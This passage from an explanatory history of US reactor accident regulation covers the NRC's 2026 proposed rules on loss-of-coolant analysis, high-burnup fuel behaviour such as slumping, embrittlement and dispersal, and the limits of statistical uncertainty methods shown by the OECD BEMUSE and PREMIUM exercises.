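The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable and supported the proposal "at a high level". It welcomed the thresholds but suggested adding limits on the consequences within each class, because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency. It also warned that the Licensing Modernization Project defines design basis events and accidents differently and uses different cut-off values, which could confuse applicants.

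The committee's most substantial objection concerned defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. Under the draft guide, a plant that complies with the existing rules automatically has enough defense in depth. The committee agreed for large light-water reactors, whose operating history shaped those rules, but found this much less clear for advanced reactors with new coolants and little operating experience. It asked the staff to explain when the claim holds and to add guidance for designs where it does not. Realistic analysis of these reactors has the same problem, since there are fewer experiments to show how wrong the codes could be.

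The committee also worried about the speed and breadth of the work. It encouraged the NRC to reduce excessive conservatism where the agency could justify the change, but cautioned that removing prescriptive requirements could unintentionally introduce weaknesses. It told the staff to use the comment period to look for gaps and contradictions.

The comment period closed on 31 August, and the NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency expected to meet the executive order's 23 November deadline. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled from the agency's website on 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the expected publication date. If the rule takes effect as proposed, the definitions will apply to new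 applications submitted at least 180 days later, and existing plants can choose to adopt them.

The committee's role is also changing. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC announced on 12 November that a separate rule will focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The rule's effect on accident analysis will depend on what counts as novel. In 2016 the committee objected to the statistics of FULL SPECTRUM, a method that extended one the NRC had already approved, and a narrow reading of the new rule could exclude such a review.

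## 1980s–2026: fuel behavior that the accident analyses had not assumed

Burnup is the energy that nuclear fuel has produced per unit of mass, measured in gigawatt-days per metric ton of uranium (GWd/MTU). By the mid-1990s, power reactors were reaching burnups twice as high as regulators had expected when they wrote the accident rules, according to an NRC research letter. The US limit is now 62 GWd/MTU, averaged along the rod with the highest burnup, and plant owners intend to ask for a higher limit.

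Long use changes both the pellets and the cladding. From the early 1980s on, researchers found four effects that licensing calculations had left out or underestimated: crumbled fuel can slump inside a rod, old pellets conduct heat less well, old cladding turns brittle sooner, and fuel can escape from burst rods.

### Crumbled fuel in a swollen tube

Fuel pellets crack during use. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the pressure outside a rod falls while the gas inside stays compressed, so the hot cladding can swell like a balloon. Broken fuel from above then drops into the swollen section, which produces more decay heat as a result, although the rod's total heat output does not increase. Experiments at several test facilities had shown this by 1984, but the accident codes of the time assumed that the fuel stayed where it was.

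NRC's *Issue 92*, the agency's record of the problem, describes a study by the contractor EG&G. In that study, slumped fuel raised the peak cladding temperature by 46 °F (26 °C) when the circumference of the cladding grew by 44%, and by 406 °F (226 °C) when it grew by 89%.

Simple geometry helps to explain the difference. If the circumference grows by a fraction s, the tube's cross-section grows by a factor of (1 + s)². Suppose that loose fragments fill 70% of the space. Each centimeter of tube then holds about 0.7(1 + s)² times as much fuel as before, but it also has 1 + s times as much surface to lose heat from. The heat crossing each square centimeter of cladding changes by a factor of

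0.7(1 + s)² / (1 + s) = 0.7(1 + s).

This is about 1.0 for 44% swelling and 1.3 for 89%, so the larger surface roughly makes up for the extra fuel in a moderate balloon but not in a large one.

Rods cannot all swell by 89% along their whole length, because at 70% they would fill all the space between them. The NRC therefore assumed that every rod swelled by 89% over one foot (30 cm), about a tenth of its length, and by 44% everywhere else.

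The agency had two reasons to leave existing analyses alone. EG&G had concluded that the known conservatism of Appendix K more than offset the effect. Later figures support this, since even 406 °F is less than the 600 °F by which Appendix K calculations exceeded the temperatures measured in LOFT. The NRC decided how urgent the issue was by estimating the risk to the public, without relying on that surplus. It used deliberately high values in the estimate, assuming, for example, that the most swollen tenth of every rod would release as much radioactivity as molten fuel.

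Even so, the estimate was only about 20 person-rem per reactor over 30 years. (A person-rem is a unit of total dose, equal to 1 rem to one person or 0.1 rem to each of ten people.) The only known remedy was to include the slumping in the calculations and accept stricter limits on local power, which would cost at least $1 million per reactor, or $50,000 per person-rem avoided. In 1995 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000. It had given the issue low priority in 1984 and now dropped it.

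The NRC added the condition that developers of more realistic models could not assume slumping was negligible, because their models would contain less conservatism to offset it. The agency expected them to calculate the effect and left the details to the review of each new method.

Conservative analysis could accommodate this discovery because the surplus was larger than the omission and affected the same quantity, but it did not show engineers how hot a swollen section would get. The NRC also did not reserve any of the surplus for slumping, and four years later it relied on the same surplus to excuse the faulty Dougall-Rohsenow formula. A realistic model required more work, but reviewers could see and challenge how it treated slumping.

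### Pellets that conduct heat less well

Uranium oxide conducts heat less well as burnup rises, because radiation damage and fission products disturb its crystal structure. The middle of the pellet then has to be hotter to push the same heat out to the surface. For a pellet that produces heat evenly, the temperature difference between center and surface is

ΔT = q / (4πk),

where q is the heat produced per meter of rod and k is the conductivity. Suppose that a rod produces 20,000 watts per meter and its conductivity falls from 3.0 to 2.4 watts per meter per degree. The difference rises from about 530 °C to 663 °C, and the average pellet temperature rises by about 66 °C. In an accident, this extra stored heat raises the first temperature peak.

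In October 2009 the NRC issued an information notice warning the industry about this loss of conductivity. According to an NRC press release, Westinghouse told the agency in December 2011 that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature in a worst-case accident at one of its plants by more than 100 °F (56 °C). On 13 December the NRC issued a second notice, 2011-21, which warned that the calculated temperatures for a number of plants could exceed 2200 °F.

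In 2012, the NRC asked 11 nuclear plants for information to confirm that they could keep running with enough margin. Eric Leeds, who directed its reactor office, said that Westinghouse needed to do more to account for the effect in its fuel codes (Nuclear Engineering International, *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*).

An error of 100 °F is twice the threshold at which an owner must report to the NRC within 30 days. The NRC equates 15 °F with 1% of power, so the error is equivalent to a power increase of almost 7%, more than the 5% that the NRC had expected in 1988.

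Neither the conservative nor the best-estimate approach had prevented the error. Appendix K has required analysts since 1974 to calculate the fuel's thermal conductivity as a function of burnup, but nobody in 1974 had measurements for fuel with such high burnup.

Analysts using realistic methods also recognized that conductivity mattered. The CSAU group varied it as one of seven inputs, and Westinghouse's HOTSPOT program varied it too. But analysts vary an input around the value they believe to be correct. If they sample conductivities from 2.7 to 3.3 and the true value for old fuel is 2.4, no run will use the true value.

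With either method, a calculated temperature 300 °F below the criterion left enough margin to absorb the error. Owners who had used most of that margin to raise power no longer had enough, and realistic methods made such increases easier.

Outsiders could check little of this. According to an NRC transcript, subcommittees of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards met to examine the effect on older fuel codes and on safety analyses. The committee closed some of the presentations because they contained the companies' confidential information, and no member of the public had sent comments or asked to speak.

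### Cladding that turns brittle sooner

The 2200 °F and 17% limits were based on tests of new cladding. In 1997 the NRC began a research program on used cladding, with experiments at Argonne National Laboratory, the Kurchatov Institute in Russia and the Halden reactor in Norway. Based on the results, the NRC acknowledges in its July 2026 proposal that the two limits "may not always ensure" that the cladding stays ductile.

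Hot water slowly corrodes zirconium during normal operation and produces hydrogen, some of which the metal absorbs. In an accident, this hydrogen speeds up the oxygen embrittlement that the 1974 limits were meant to control, so a corroded rod can become brittle at less than 17% oxidation.

Oxygen can also enter the cladding from the inside. As a rod ages, the gap between the pellets and the cladding closes and the two surfaces bond. At the high temperatures of an accident, oxygen from the bonded layer and the fuel can move into the metal. The 1974 rule counts oxidation of the inner surface only where a rod has burst, but this process can also happen in rods that have not burst.

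A third mechanism is breakaway oxidation. The oxide that forms on the cladding in very hot steam is normally dense and protects the metal beneath it, but stress or impurities at the surface can make the oxide change to another crystal form, which cracks. The reaction then speeds up and hydrogen enters the metal through the cracks. Every zirconium alloy will do this if it spends long enough in hot steam, but the time depends on the alloy's composition and on manufacturing details such as surface roughness. Peak temperature alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger, especially in a slow accident.

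Burst sections are weaker still, because steam enters through the opening and the surrounding metal absorbs a lot of hydrogen. To measure their strength, researchers burst cladding samples, oxidized them in steam and cooled them suddenly with water. Longer exposure to steam left the damaged region weaker, and hydrogen already in the metal weakened it further.

The NRC chose a single hydrogen-based limit for the whole rod instead of a separate strength requirement for burst sections, and accepted that parts of a burst section may still turn brittle. It had no absolute standard for how much strength is enough, because nobody has a credible analysis of the forces on the rods in a damaged core. The commissioners had also lacked such an analysis in 1973.

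This discovery differs from the first two because it concerns the acceptance criterion, which conservative and realistic analyses share. Suppose, as an invented example, that hydrogen makes an old rod brittle at 8% oxidation, below the 17% limit, and that a real accident would oxidize it by 4%. A conservative analysis gives 12% and a realistic one gives 5%. Both results pass the 17% limit, and the rod survives because its actual oxidation stays below 8%.

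If the owner raises the power until the calculated oxidation reaches 16%, and real oxidation grows in the same proportion, real oxidation is about 5% under the conservative analysis and the rod survives, but about 13% under the realistic analysis and the rod is brittle. Some other limit would probably stop the owner first, but the conservative analysis accidentally protects against a criterion that is too lax. Once the regulator corrects the criterion to 8%, the realistic analysis has the advantage. At the original power, it can show that the rod would survive, while the conservative result of 12% fails a safe rod.

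### Fuel outside the rods

The AEC expected some rods to swell and burst in an accident but assumed that the pellets would stay inside them. In its 1973 opinion, it sought to prevent swollen cladding from blocking the water channels and pellets from falling into a heap. The commissioners thought that the temperature and oxidation limits would prevent both, which made the separate requirement for a coolable core almost superfluous, but they kept it because it was fundamental.

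Two sets of experiments undermined the assumption in 2006. At Argonne, rods with local burnups of up to 64 GWd/MTU lost roughly one pellet's worth of fuel in a simulated accident, which the researchers did not consider important for safety. Then, in April, engineers at Halden tested a piece of rod with a local burnup of 91.5 GWd/MTU. A large amount of fuel escaped from above the opening in the rod, and more than 40% of the fuel in the specimen had turned almost to powder.

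The burnup of the Halden fuel was far beyond what the NRC allows. In 2008 the agency's researchers concluded that the existing limit was "probably low enough" to prevent a significant loss. But the limit of 62 GWd/MTU is an average along a rod, and the NRC now puts the threshold for fine fragmentation at a local burnup of 55 GWd/MTU. Some fuel in operating reactors can therefore already fragment in this way, though it may not be hot enough to burst its cladding.

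In October 2011 the NRC accepted fuel dispersal for screening as a possible generic safety issue. A 2012 review called for more experiments on how much fuel escapes and what happens to it afterward. In 2015 the staff found "no imminent safety concern" for operating plants. By 2021 researchers had set conservative bounds on how much fuel could escape, but not on the consequences.

Those consequences depend on where the particles go. They could settle in the vessel, travel round the cooling circuit or reach the containment building. Particles that collect on the spacer grids, which hold the rods apart, could heat the cladding from outside while the fuel heats it from inside, and the metal might melt. An expert panel convened for the NRC used a ranking table like the one in CSAU to sort these possibilities. The panel thought some amount of dispersed fuel could be cooled and fairly simple calculations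 could bound the main effects.

Appendix K's surplus helps much less here than it did for slumping. Extra degrees in the calculated cladding temperature can offset extra heat inside a rod, but they do not show whether a pile of fuel particles elsewhere would stay cool. The higher temperature also makes more rods burst in the calculation, so a conservative analysis probably overstates how many could lose fuel. A realistic analysis counts these rods more accurately, but it also needs a model of what escapes and where it settles. Both approaches had missed the process, which engineers found by testing fuel with burnup well above the permitted limit.

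### Two proposals that did not become rules

The NRC staff first tried to correct the embrittlement limits with a rule called 50.46c. The rule would have replaced the prescribed limits with performance requirements based on the new research, and applied those requirements to other types of fuel and cladding. The staff decided not to wait for ongoing research on dispersal, and sent the final draft to the commissioners in March 2016.

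The commissioners returned the draft in April 2024, eight years later. They told the staff to take account of risk, to consider embrittlement together with dispersal and the likelihood of large breaks, and to ask whether limits such as 2200 °F belonged in a rule or only in guidance. There is a good argument for considering the issues together, since the same accident involves all of them. But the old limits stayed in force in the meantime, and the agency had known of their weakness since at least 2008.

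Ralph O. Meyer had proposed a simpler answer in August 2022. According to NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), he petitioned to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the number of burst rods. No more than 1% of rods could burst in a small-break accident, or 10% in a large-break one. Meyer said German plants already had to meet these burst limits.

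Meyer argued that the existing criteria do not keep the core coolable once fuel can leave the rods. Meyer also considered calculations of temperature and oxidation inside a burst section very uncertain, and thought people misunderstood the reasons for the limits. A cap on bursts directly limits the event that releases fuel. If 10% of the rods in a 39,000-rod core burst and each lost one pellet, as in the Argonne tests, the 3,900 lost pellets would roughly equal the contents of ten rods. If they lost fuel as the Halden specimen did, the amount would be far greater, so the right cap depends on burnup. Meyer based the two percentages on engineering judgment and wanted further research to refine them.

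The NRC received twelve submissions on the petition. Four, from Westinghouse, Framatome, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) and a group of plant owners, opposed it, and the other eight came from Meyer. In one, Meyer asked that owners at least report how many rods would burst, so that the agency could judge whether it needed to act soon. The NRC refused because it was satisfied that fuel dispersal at permitted burnups would not threaten cooling on a large scale.

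In July 2025 the agency denied the petition, saying that it preferred an approach based on risk and performance rather than fixed limits. That is a reason to choose a different kind of rule, but it does not address Meyer's claim that the present criteria fail to control dispersal. A year later the agency itself proposed new requirements to control it.

### Reclassifying the largest breaks

The July 2026 package includes a voluntary rule, section 50.46a, that divides pipe breaks into two groups at a "transition break size". For a pressurized water reactor, this is the size of the largest pipe connected to the main cooling circuit, usually 10 to 11 inches (about 25 to 28 cm) in inside diameter. The main pipes are about 30 inches (76 cm) in diameter. If one breaks completely and water leaves from both ends, the break area is roughly 15 times that of a break at the transition size.

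| | Breaks up to the transition size | Larger breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Design basis | Beyond design basis |
| Calculation | Appendix K, or a realistic model with 95% probability | Best estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty |
| Equipment failure | Worst single failure | None assumed |
| Outside power | Lost | May be available |
| Equipment that counts | Safety-grade only | Ordinary equipment too, under certain conditions |

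Plants would still have to show that they could cope with the largest break. The NRC expects the easier calculation to "eliminate or greatly reduce" the calculated amount of dispersed fuel. It presents this as an approach to use until there is better data on the consequences of dispersal.

NRC's *Draft Rule Conceptual Basis and Draft Rule Language for Proposed Rulemaking* (2004) set out the same division two years before the Halden test. NEI had petitioned in 2002 for a smaller maximum break, and companies hoped the change would allow power increases, better use of fuel and slower-starting emergency generators. The agency wanted to remove constraints it considered out of proportion to the risk. A final draft of the rule reached the commissioners in 2010.

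The case for the division is that large pipes rarely break. A panel of experts estimated the break sizes that would occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, and the NRC increased the size to allow for causes the panel had not considered. To check whether the estimates still held, the agency calculated crack growth over 80 years, consulted two members of the original panel and compared recent pipe failures with earlier ones. Estimated frequencies of large breaks were lower for the years since 2005 than for 1970 to 2004. These findings are good reasons to think the estimate is not too low, but all the actual ruptures were in pipes less than 2 inches wide, so the estimate for large pipes still comes from models and judgment. Plants that adopt the rule would have to inspect a sample of welds in their largest pipes and check whether earthquakes pose a greater threat at their own site.

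The easier calculation can miss possible rod bursts, as the invented plant illustrates. With all the pumps working and every input at its most likely value, its peak cladding temperature was 700 °C. Suppose that this is the temperature of its hottest high-burnup rod, and that such rods burst at 800 °C. The best-estimate analysis then predicts no bursts and no dispersal. If the uncertainty is as large as in the plant's earlier analysis, however, the real temperature would exceed 800 °C in about 14% of these accidents. The risk is still small. If the break happens at most once in 100,000 years, a break that also bursts such a rod happens at most about once in 700,000 years. But the argument that the risk is small rests mainly on the low frequency of the break, and the calculated absence of dispersal adds less support than it seems to.

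The owner could also use the new freedom to change the plant. At 12 °C per percent of added power, an 8% increase would raise the best estimate to 796 °C. The analysis would still show no bursts, but about half of these accidents would now cause them. The NRC lists power increases and higher burnup among the changes that the rule could allow, and both can make dispersal worse. The owner could then rely on the same analytical margin both to address dispersal and to justify these changes.

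The proposal contains some protection against this. Any increase in overall risk would have to be small, independent layers of defense would have to remain, and the NRC would review most changes before owners made them. Owners could make minor changes without that review if the NRC had approved their procedure for identifying which changes are minor. None of these conditions requires owners to allow for uncertainty in the temperature of a large-break accident. The same package includes a draft guide for other rare events that does call for an evaluation of key uncertainties, and it is hard to see why the largest pipe break should need less.

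### A new meaning for "coolable"

The proposed rule, 50.46a, would also change what counts as a coolable core. For fifty years, regulators had understood the term to mean that pellets stay inside rods and rods stay inside their bundles. Under the new rule, an owner could try to show that fuel remains coolable after some of it has escaped. The NRC concedes that no one has developed the detailed models and tests needed to show this, or set a limit on how much fuel may escape. The NRC would still rule out melting and widespread shattering of brittle cladding. For the largest breaks, however, it might accept some brittle failures, although there has been little research on how much fuel they would release.

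The 2200 °F limit would move from the rule to a draft guide, DG-1263, along with new limits on oxidation. Researchers did not test cladding above 2200 °F for the revised limits, so that temperature remains the maximum, and old cladding may need a lower limit. A company with a new type of cladding could justify different values without asking for an exemption. The drawback is that the agency can change guidance more easily than a rule, and applicants can propose alternatives to it.

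At present, owners report errors in their models according to the change in peak temperature. An error that keeps the cladding hot for longer can make it more brittle without raising the peak, so the new criteria would also require a report when calculated oxidation changes by one percentage point. Owners would have 60 days to report instead of 30. The NRC could still restrict a reactor's operation if researchers discovered a phenomenon that was unknown when it approved the plant's method.

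### What the industry and its critics wanted

In 2023 and early 2024, companies and advocacy groups commented on five options the NRC published for dealing with fuel dispersal. NEI, Westinghouse and the owners of boiling water reactors supported moving large breaks beyond the design basis, but wanted a separate rule for this because they feared it would otherwise delay permission to use the more highly enriched fuel they need for higher burnup. NEI, Westinghouse and Framatome expected a true best-estimate analysis to show that no high-burnup rods would burst. That is plausible, since old fuel usually produces less power than new fuel, but the conclusion is most useful when analysts also state its uncertainty.

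NEI and Westinghouse also supported a plan from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. The plan would use fracture mechanics to show that a large pipe leaks long enough before it breaks for operators to find the leak and act. The largest breaks would then be prevented, leaving no fuel dispersal to calculate. The NRC has accepted this reasoning for some purposes at pressurized water reactors but has not let owners use it to design emergency cooling.

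The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and two members of the public opposed any approach that allows fuel to disperse. Another person asked the NRC to wait for more research. Forbidding dispersal has the merit of keeping the rule's original aim of holding the fuel in place. It would probably also limit burnup, or force owners to prove that almost no old rods burst. The NRC chose to reclassify large breaks partly because it could reuse the drafts of 50.46a and 50.46c and finish sooner.

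Reviewers had little time to look for gaps in the result. The whole package was 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and the comment period was 45 days. The agency had eight proposals with comment periods in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

Section 50.46a was still a proposal in early December 2026. If it takes effect, plant owners will be able to adopt its fuel criteria without its other provisions, but none will have to. Plants that stay with the present rule will keep the 1974 limits, and the NRC will continue to check each year that their cladding would survive an accident. The agency may write new requirements for these plants if too few owners switch.

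## 1990s–2026: errors that varying the inputs cannot reveal

Fuel slumping and dispersal are real cases of model-form error. The codes lacked the physics, so it was missing from every run. A 95/95 limit covers only the results that a particular code would give if its inputs varied as the analysts assumed. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *OECD/CSNI Workshop on Best Estimate Methods and Uncertainty Evaluations* (2013), Glaeser applies the confidence to the combined influence of "all the characterized uncertainties", which excludes any effect that nobody has characterized.

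### Fifty-nine runs of a biased code

The invented plant shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Its code gives peak cladding temperatures that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 800 °C and a 95th percentile of 950 °C. Suppose again that the code omits a process that makes the real cladding 150 °C hotter in every accident, so the true 95th percentile is 1100 °C. The table compares two ways of calculating a 95/95 limit with this code.

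| | Largest of 59 runs | Fourth largest of 153 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported temperature | 1011 °C | 981 °C |
| Stated confidence of covering 95% of outcomes | 95% | 95% |
| Actual chance of covering 95% of real outcomes | 3% | About 0.0001% |
| Real outcomes below the average reported temperature | 75% | 63% |

The extra runs bring the reported value closer to 950 °C, which is correct for the code but too low for the plant. The 59-run limit has a 3% chance of being high enough only because it varies more between sets of runs.

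After the 10% power increase, about 7% of real accidents would exceed the 1204 °C criterion, so the plant should fail the safety analysis. A 59-run analysis would pass it about 1% of the time with a correct code but about 95% of the time with the biased code, and nothing in the biased code's 59 results would look unusual.

### Where shared errors come from

All accident codes simplify the flow of steam and water. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011), the codes leave out some interactions between the two and use a single average velocity across a pipe, although real flow is uneven. Analysts cannot make up for a term missing from the equations by varying the coefficients of the other terms. If they choose very wide ranges, the spread of results may happen to include the true value, but they cannot know this without an experiment.

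Errors can also cancel in a small test but not at full size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code overstates the heat from a test rig's metal walls, which makes the calculated cladding 60 °C too hot, and also overstates the cooling by droplets, which makes the cladding 60 °C too cool. The code then matches the test exactly. A power station has much less wall per liter of water, so the wall error might add only 10 °C there. If the droplet error stayed the same, the calculated cladding would be 50 °C too cool.

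The size of the calculation cells also matters, because a code gives each cell one average condition. In BEMUSE, an exercise that the OECD's nuclear agency ran from 2004 to 2010, teams divided the LOFT test reactor into 82 to 673 cells. They split the 1.7-meter-high core into 5 to 18 layers, each 9 to 34 cm tall. Conditions at a quench front change over a much shorter distance, and a coarse model blurs them unless the code adds a finer grid. Every run in a sample normally uses the same cells, so varying the inputs does not reveal this error.

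Analysts must also choose which accident to calculate. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the water level cut back the emergency cooling. A 95/95 limit for a large pipe break with automatic cooling contains no information about that sequence, however well the analysts chose their inputs.

### Ten teams and one experiment

An earlier OECD study had shown how much the results depend on the team. In the late 1990s, five groups applied different uncertainty methods to a small-break test in a Japanese rig. Their ranges for the pressure and the remaining water were similar, but those for the peak cladding temperature differed significantly.

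BEMUSE repeated the comparison for large breaks, starting with LOFT test L2-5. Before estimating any uncertainties, fourteen teams each made one best-estimate calculation, using seven codes among them. The calculated peak temperatures spanned 280 °C, from 697 °C to 977 °C. The first of the test's two measured peaks was 789 °C.

Each team then made the same set of changes, one input at a time. The resulting peak temperatures spanned about 350 °C for two teams and about 800 °C for two others. Some teams found that a change lowered the temperature when most found that it raised it. The teams disagreed partly because some of the changes were unrealistically large and took the codes outside the conditions they had been tested for. Misunderstanding also contributed, since one team used the highest value of an input where the instructions gave the lowest.

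Ten of the teams then calculated uncertainty bands from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Nine sampled the inputs and used Wilks's formula, while the University of Pisa used its own method. The table gives their results, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007).

| Result | Width of the teams' bands | Bands that enclosed the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| First temperature peak | 138 to 471 °C | 9 of 10 |
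| Second temperature peak | 127 to 599 °C | 9 of 10 |
| Highest cladding temperature, throughout the test | 100 to 700 °C | 8 of 10 |
| Pressure above the core, throughout the test | 2 to 20 atmospheres, excluding Pisa | Roughly 6 of 10 |
| Time when the emergency tanks started to empty | 0.7 to 15.5 seconds | 6 of 10, one only just |
| Time when the whole core was wet again | 10 to more than 78 seconds | 10 of 10 |

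If the codes and input ranges had been right, at least nine in ten bands should usually have enclosed the measurement. The temperature bands come close to this, but the bands for the timing of the tanks fall well short. All ten bands are for the same experiment, so they are not independent tests of the methods.

The temperature results are weaker evidence than they look, because the test was more than twenty years old and its outcome was public. Under the GRS method, which most teams followed, analysts whose band misses the data go back and change the uncertain inputs. A very wide band would also contain almost any result. The agency classed only three teams' bands for the highest cladding temperature as narrow, and two of those three missed the data.

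One of the two was the Swiss team, which made 150 runs, more than any other team. Its upper limit for the second peak was still below the measured temperature, because its best estimate was too low and its band was narrow. In a licensing analysis, this would have erred in the unsafe direction. The true shortfall may have been larger, since LOFT's external thermometers cooled the cladding they measured.

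### How the teams chose their inputs

The nine teams that sampled inputs each varied between 13 and 64 of them, for a total of about 150 different inputs. Only decay heat and film boiling (the cooling of a hot rod through a layer of steam) appeared on every team's list. The teams used different codes, but that explains only part of the variation in their lists.

The teams also disagreed about the ranges. Even where LOFT's documents gave an uncertainty, most teams read it as two standard deviations and one read it as a single standard deviation, which made that team's range twice as wide. Teams using the code RELAP5 took their range for film boiling from the RELAP5 manual. The French atomic energy commission compared its code with experiments and attributed the whole mismatch to film boiling, which gave a much wider range. GRS also used experiments but considered several heat-transfer formulas.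 For many other inputs, the teams relied on expert judgment.

They also treated almost all the inputs as independent, mainly because they found it hard to tell which were related. Two errors with a common cause can reinforce each other, and independent sampling will produce that combination too rarely.

Another French team discarded 11 of its 59 runs because they failed partway through. The remaining 48 would support only about 91% confidence. The runs generally failed late in the accident, and teams usually checked that the results were normal up to that point, but that check does not show how hot the cladding would have become afterward.

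### From LOFT to Zion

For the second stage of the exercise, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had fourteen teams analyze a large break at Zion, a Westinghouse power plant near Chicago that had already closed. No such break ever happened there, so the teams could only compare their results with one another, and nobody can say how many of the limits were right. Both their best estimates and their final limits again differed significantly. According to Glaeser, the quality of the best estimate was essential to the uncertainty result.

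The agency concluded that the methods were mature enough for licensing, but also that the differences "raise concerns about the validity of the results". Both can be true because the statistical procedure is sound but the teams disagreed about what to put into it. A regulator cannot approve a limit just because the analyst used an accepted method. The agency advised analysts to worry less about the number of runs and more about the best estimate and the input ranges. It added that an uncertainty analysis cannot make up for a code's deficiencies.

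### PREMIUM and SAPIUM

The agency's next exercise, PREMIUM, ran from 2012 to 2015 and examined how analysts derive input ranges, concentrating on reflood. Teams first derived ranges for their codes' reflood models from the German FEBA tests, in which water rose through a bundle of electrically heated rods. They then used those ranges to predict the results of the French PERICLES tests, which used a larger rig.

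The bands generally enclosed the FEBA data, which the teams had used to set the ranges, but many bands missed the PERICLES measurements. The ranges also varied widely from team to team. PERICLES was a harder test than BEMUSE because the teams had fixed their ranges before comparing their results with the PERICLES data.

A range fitted to one rig can fail in another if it compensates for errors in other parts of the code. Suppose a code models droplets badly and the analyst varies only film boiling. The analyst will find a film-boiling range that reproduces the test, but that range will partly reflect the droplet error in that rig. It will be wrong for a rig with different droplets. Both PREMIUM rigs were built to study the same process, and each differs much more from a reactor than from the other rig.

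The agency responded with the SAPIUM project, which published a common procedure in 2020. Analysts first define the problem, then assemble the relevant experiments and judge how well these cover the conditions of the accident. Next they check the code, derive the input ranges and test them, preferably on data they have not used before. The procedure addresses the weaknesses that PREMIUM exposed, but if no experiment reproduces the conditions in a full-size reactor, the analyst can only document the gap and make a judgment about it.

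### Correcting the result instead of the inputs

Statisticians have a more direct way to represent a faulty model. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that analysts add a term for the model's error. In its simplest form,

measurement = code(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where x describes the conditions of the test, θ stands for the uncertain inputs, δ is the discrepancy between the code and reality, and ε is the measurement error. The analyst estimates θ and δ together from the data. The method assumes that δ changes smoothly, so that a code which is 50 °C too low in one test is probably about 50 °C too low in a very similar one.

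Different combinations of θ and δ can fit the same data. In an invented example, cladding in a test reaches 700 °C and the code predicts 650 °C. The analyst can match the test either by reducing the heat transfer in the code by 10% or by adding a discrepancy of 50 °C. For a power station, the first correction might give 860 °C and the second 830 °C, and the test cannot show which is right. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that adding a discrepancy term is not enough unless analysts also have realistic information about how the discrepancy behaves.

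Far from the test conditions, the estimate of δ returns to the analyst's initial assumption, usually an average of zero with some spread. A large spread gives the plant a wide uncertainty band, which reflects how little is known there, but a small spread gives a narrow band that the test data do not justify.

The University of Pisa's method, which the team at Atucha II used, also uses errors in the result, so it can include the effect of missing physics. But it does not separate the causes of those errors, so it cannot reveal errors that cancelled in the tests. In BEMUSE, Pisa's uncertainty bands enclosed the temperature data, but its band for the timing of the emergency tanks was 15.5 seconds wide, compared with 5.1 seconds or less for the other teams.

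The NRC objected to a similar method from Siemens. Glaeser reports that the agency was concerned about cancelling errors and asked the company to vary the inputs instead. It was also concerned that small test rigs distort the physics. These are good objections, but varying the inputs does not remove cancelling errors. If two errors cancelled when analysts tested the code, both are still present in the runs with varied inputs.

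### Added allowances, other codes and other barriers

Analysts can also add a fixed allowance, or bias, for a known error, as the CSAU group did for faults that depended on scale. In BEMUSE, a South Korean team considered adding one for water bypass and steam binding. Such an allowance is transparent and easy to review, but analysts must find the error first.

Comparing independent codes can reveal an error that nobody suspected. If two codes' predictions differ by 200 °C, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because developers often use the same experiments and published formulas. In BEMUSE, nine of the ten best estimates were too low during at least part of the test, and those nine included results from all five codes the teams used. Averaging the ten would not have removed an error that most of them shared. The teams had also worked from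 the same description of the reactor, so the codes may not have been the only cause.

Defense in depth can protect against a code error that nobody has found. If the cladding becomes hotter than the code predicted, a strong containment building can still hold the radioactive material, whatever caused the error. But this protection requires the barriers to be independent. An event that disables the emergency pumps may also disable the equipment that cools the containment, and an owner may use an optimistic calculation to justify weaker equipment elsewhere.

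The NRC's July 2026 package would let owners use risk calculations to approve more plant changes themselves, as long as they keep adequate safety margins and defense in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found little guidance on how owners should judge either one, and recommended that the NRC examine those judgments in its early audits and adjust the guidance if necessary.

### Does pessimism protect against the unknown?

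The case for deliberate pessimism is that it has worked. Appendix K's surplus margin covered the Dougall-Rohsenow formula and the slumping of crumbled fuel, although nobody had designed it to cover either. A realistic analysis replaces this surplus with an allowance for identified errors. Some errors will always remain unidentified, so the realistic result is likely to be less certain than it appears.

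The argument against relying on conservative assumptions is that an assumption is pessimistic only for a particular result, which is why the same surplus helps much less with dispersed fuel. Glaeser adds that conservative models can predict a misleading sequence of events, so an engineer may prepare for the wrong accident.

In a GRS example of a large break at a German reactor, engineers ran the realistic code ATHLET once with pessimistic values for the reactor power, decay heat, fuel conductivity, the gap inside the fuel rods and the tank water temperature. They then compared the run with a 95/95 limit from random sampling. The pessimistic run bounded the peak temperature, mainly because of the values chosen for the fuel conductivity and the gap. At other times in the accident, however, the 95/95 limit was higher, so the run may not have bounded the oxidation. Several countries accepted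 this kind of analysis as conservative, but the United States did not.

This example counts against pessimistic inputs more than against pessimism in general. Regulators could instead require a reserve on the final result, as Commissioner Asselstine suggested in the 1980s. A reserve of 100 °C covers any error that lowers the calculated peak temperature by less than 100 °C, whatever its cause. It would have covered the 89 °C programming mistake in the CSAU code and perhaps the loss of fuel conductivity, which had an effect of more than 56 °C. It would not have covered slumping in a badly swollen rod, which had an effect of up to 226 °C.

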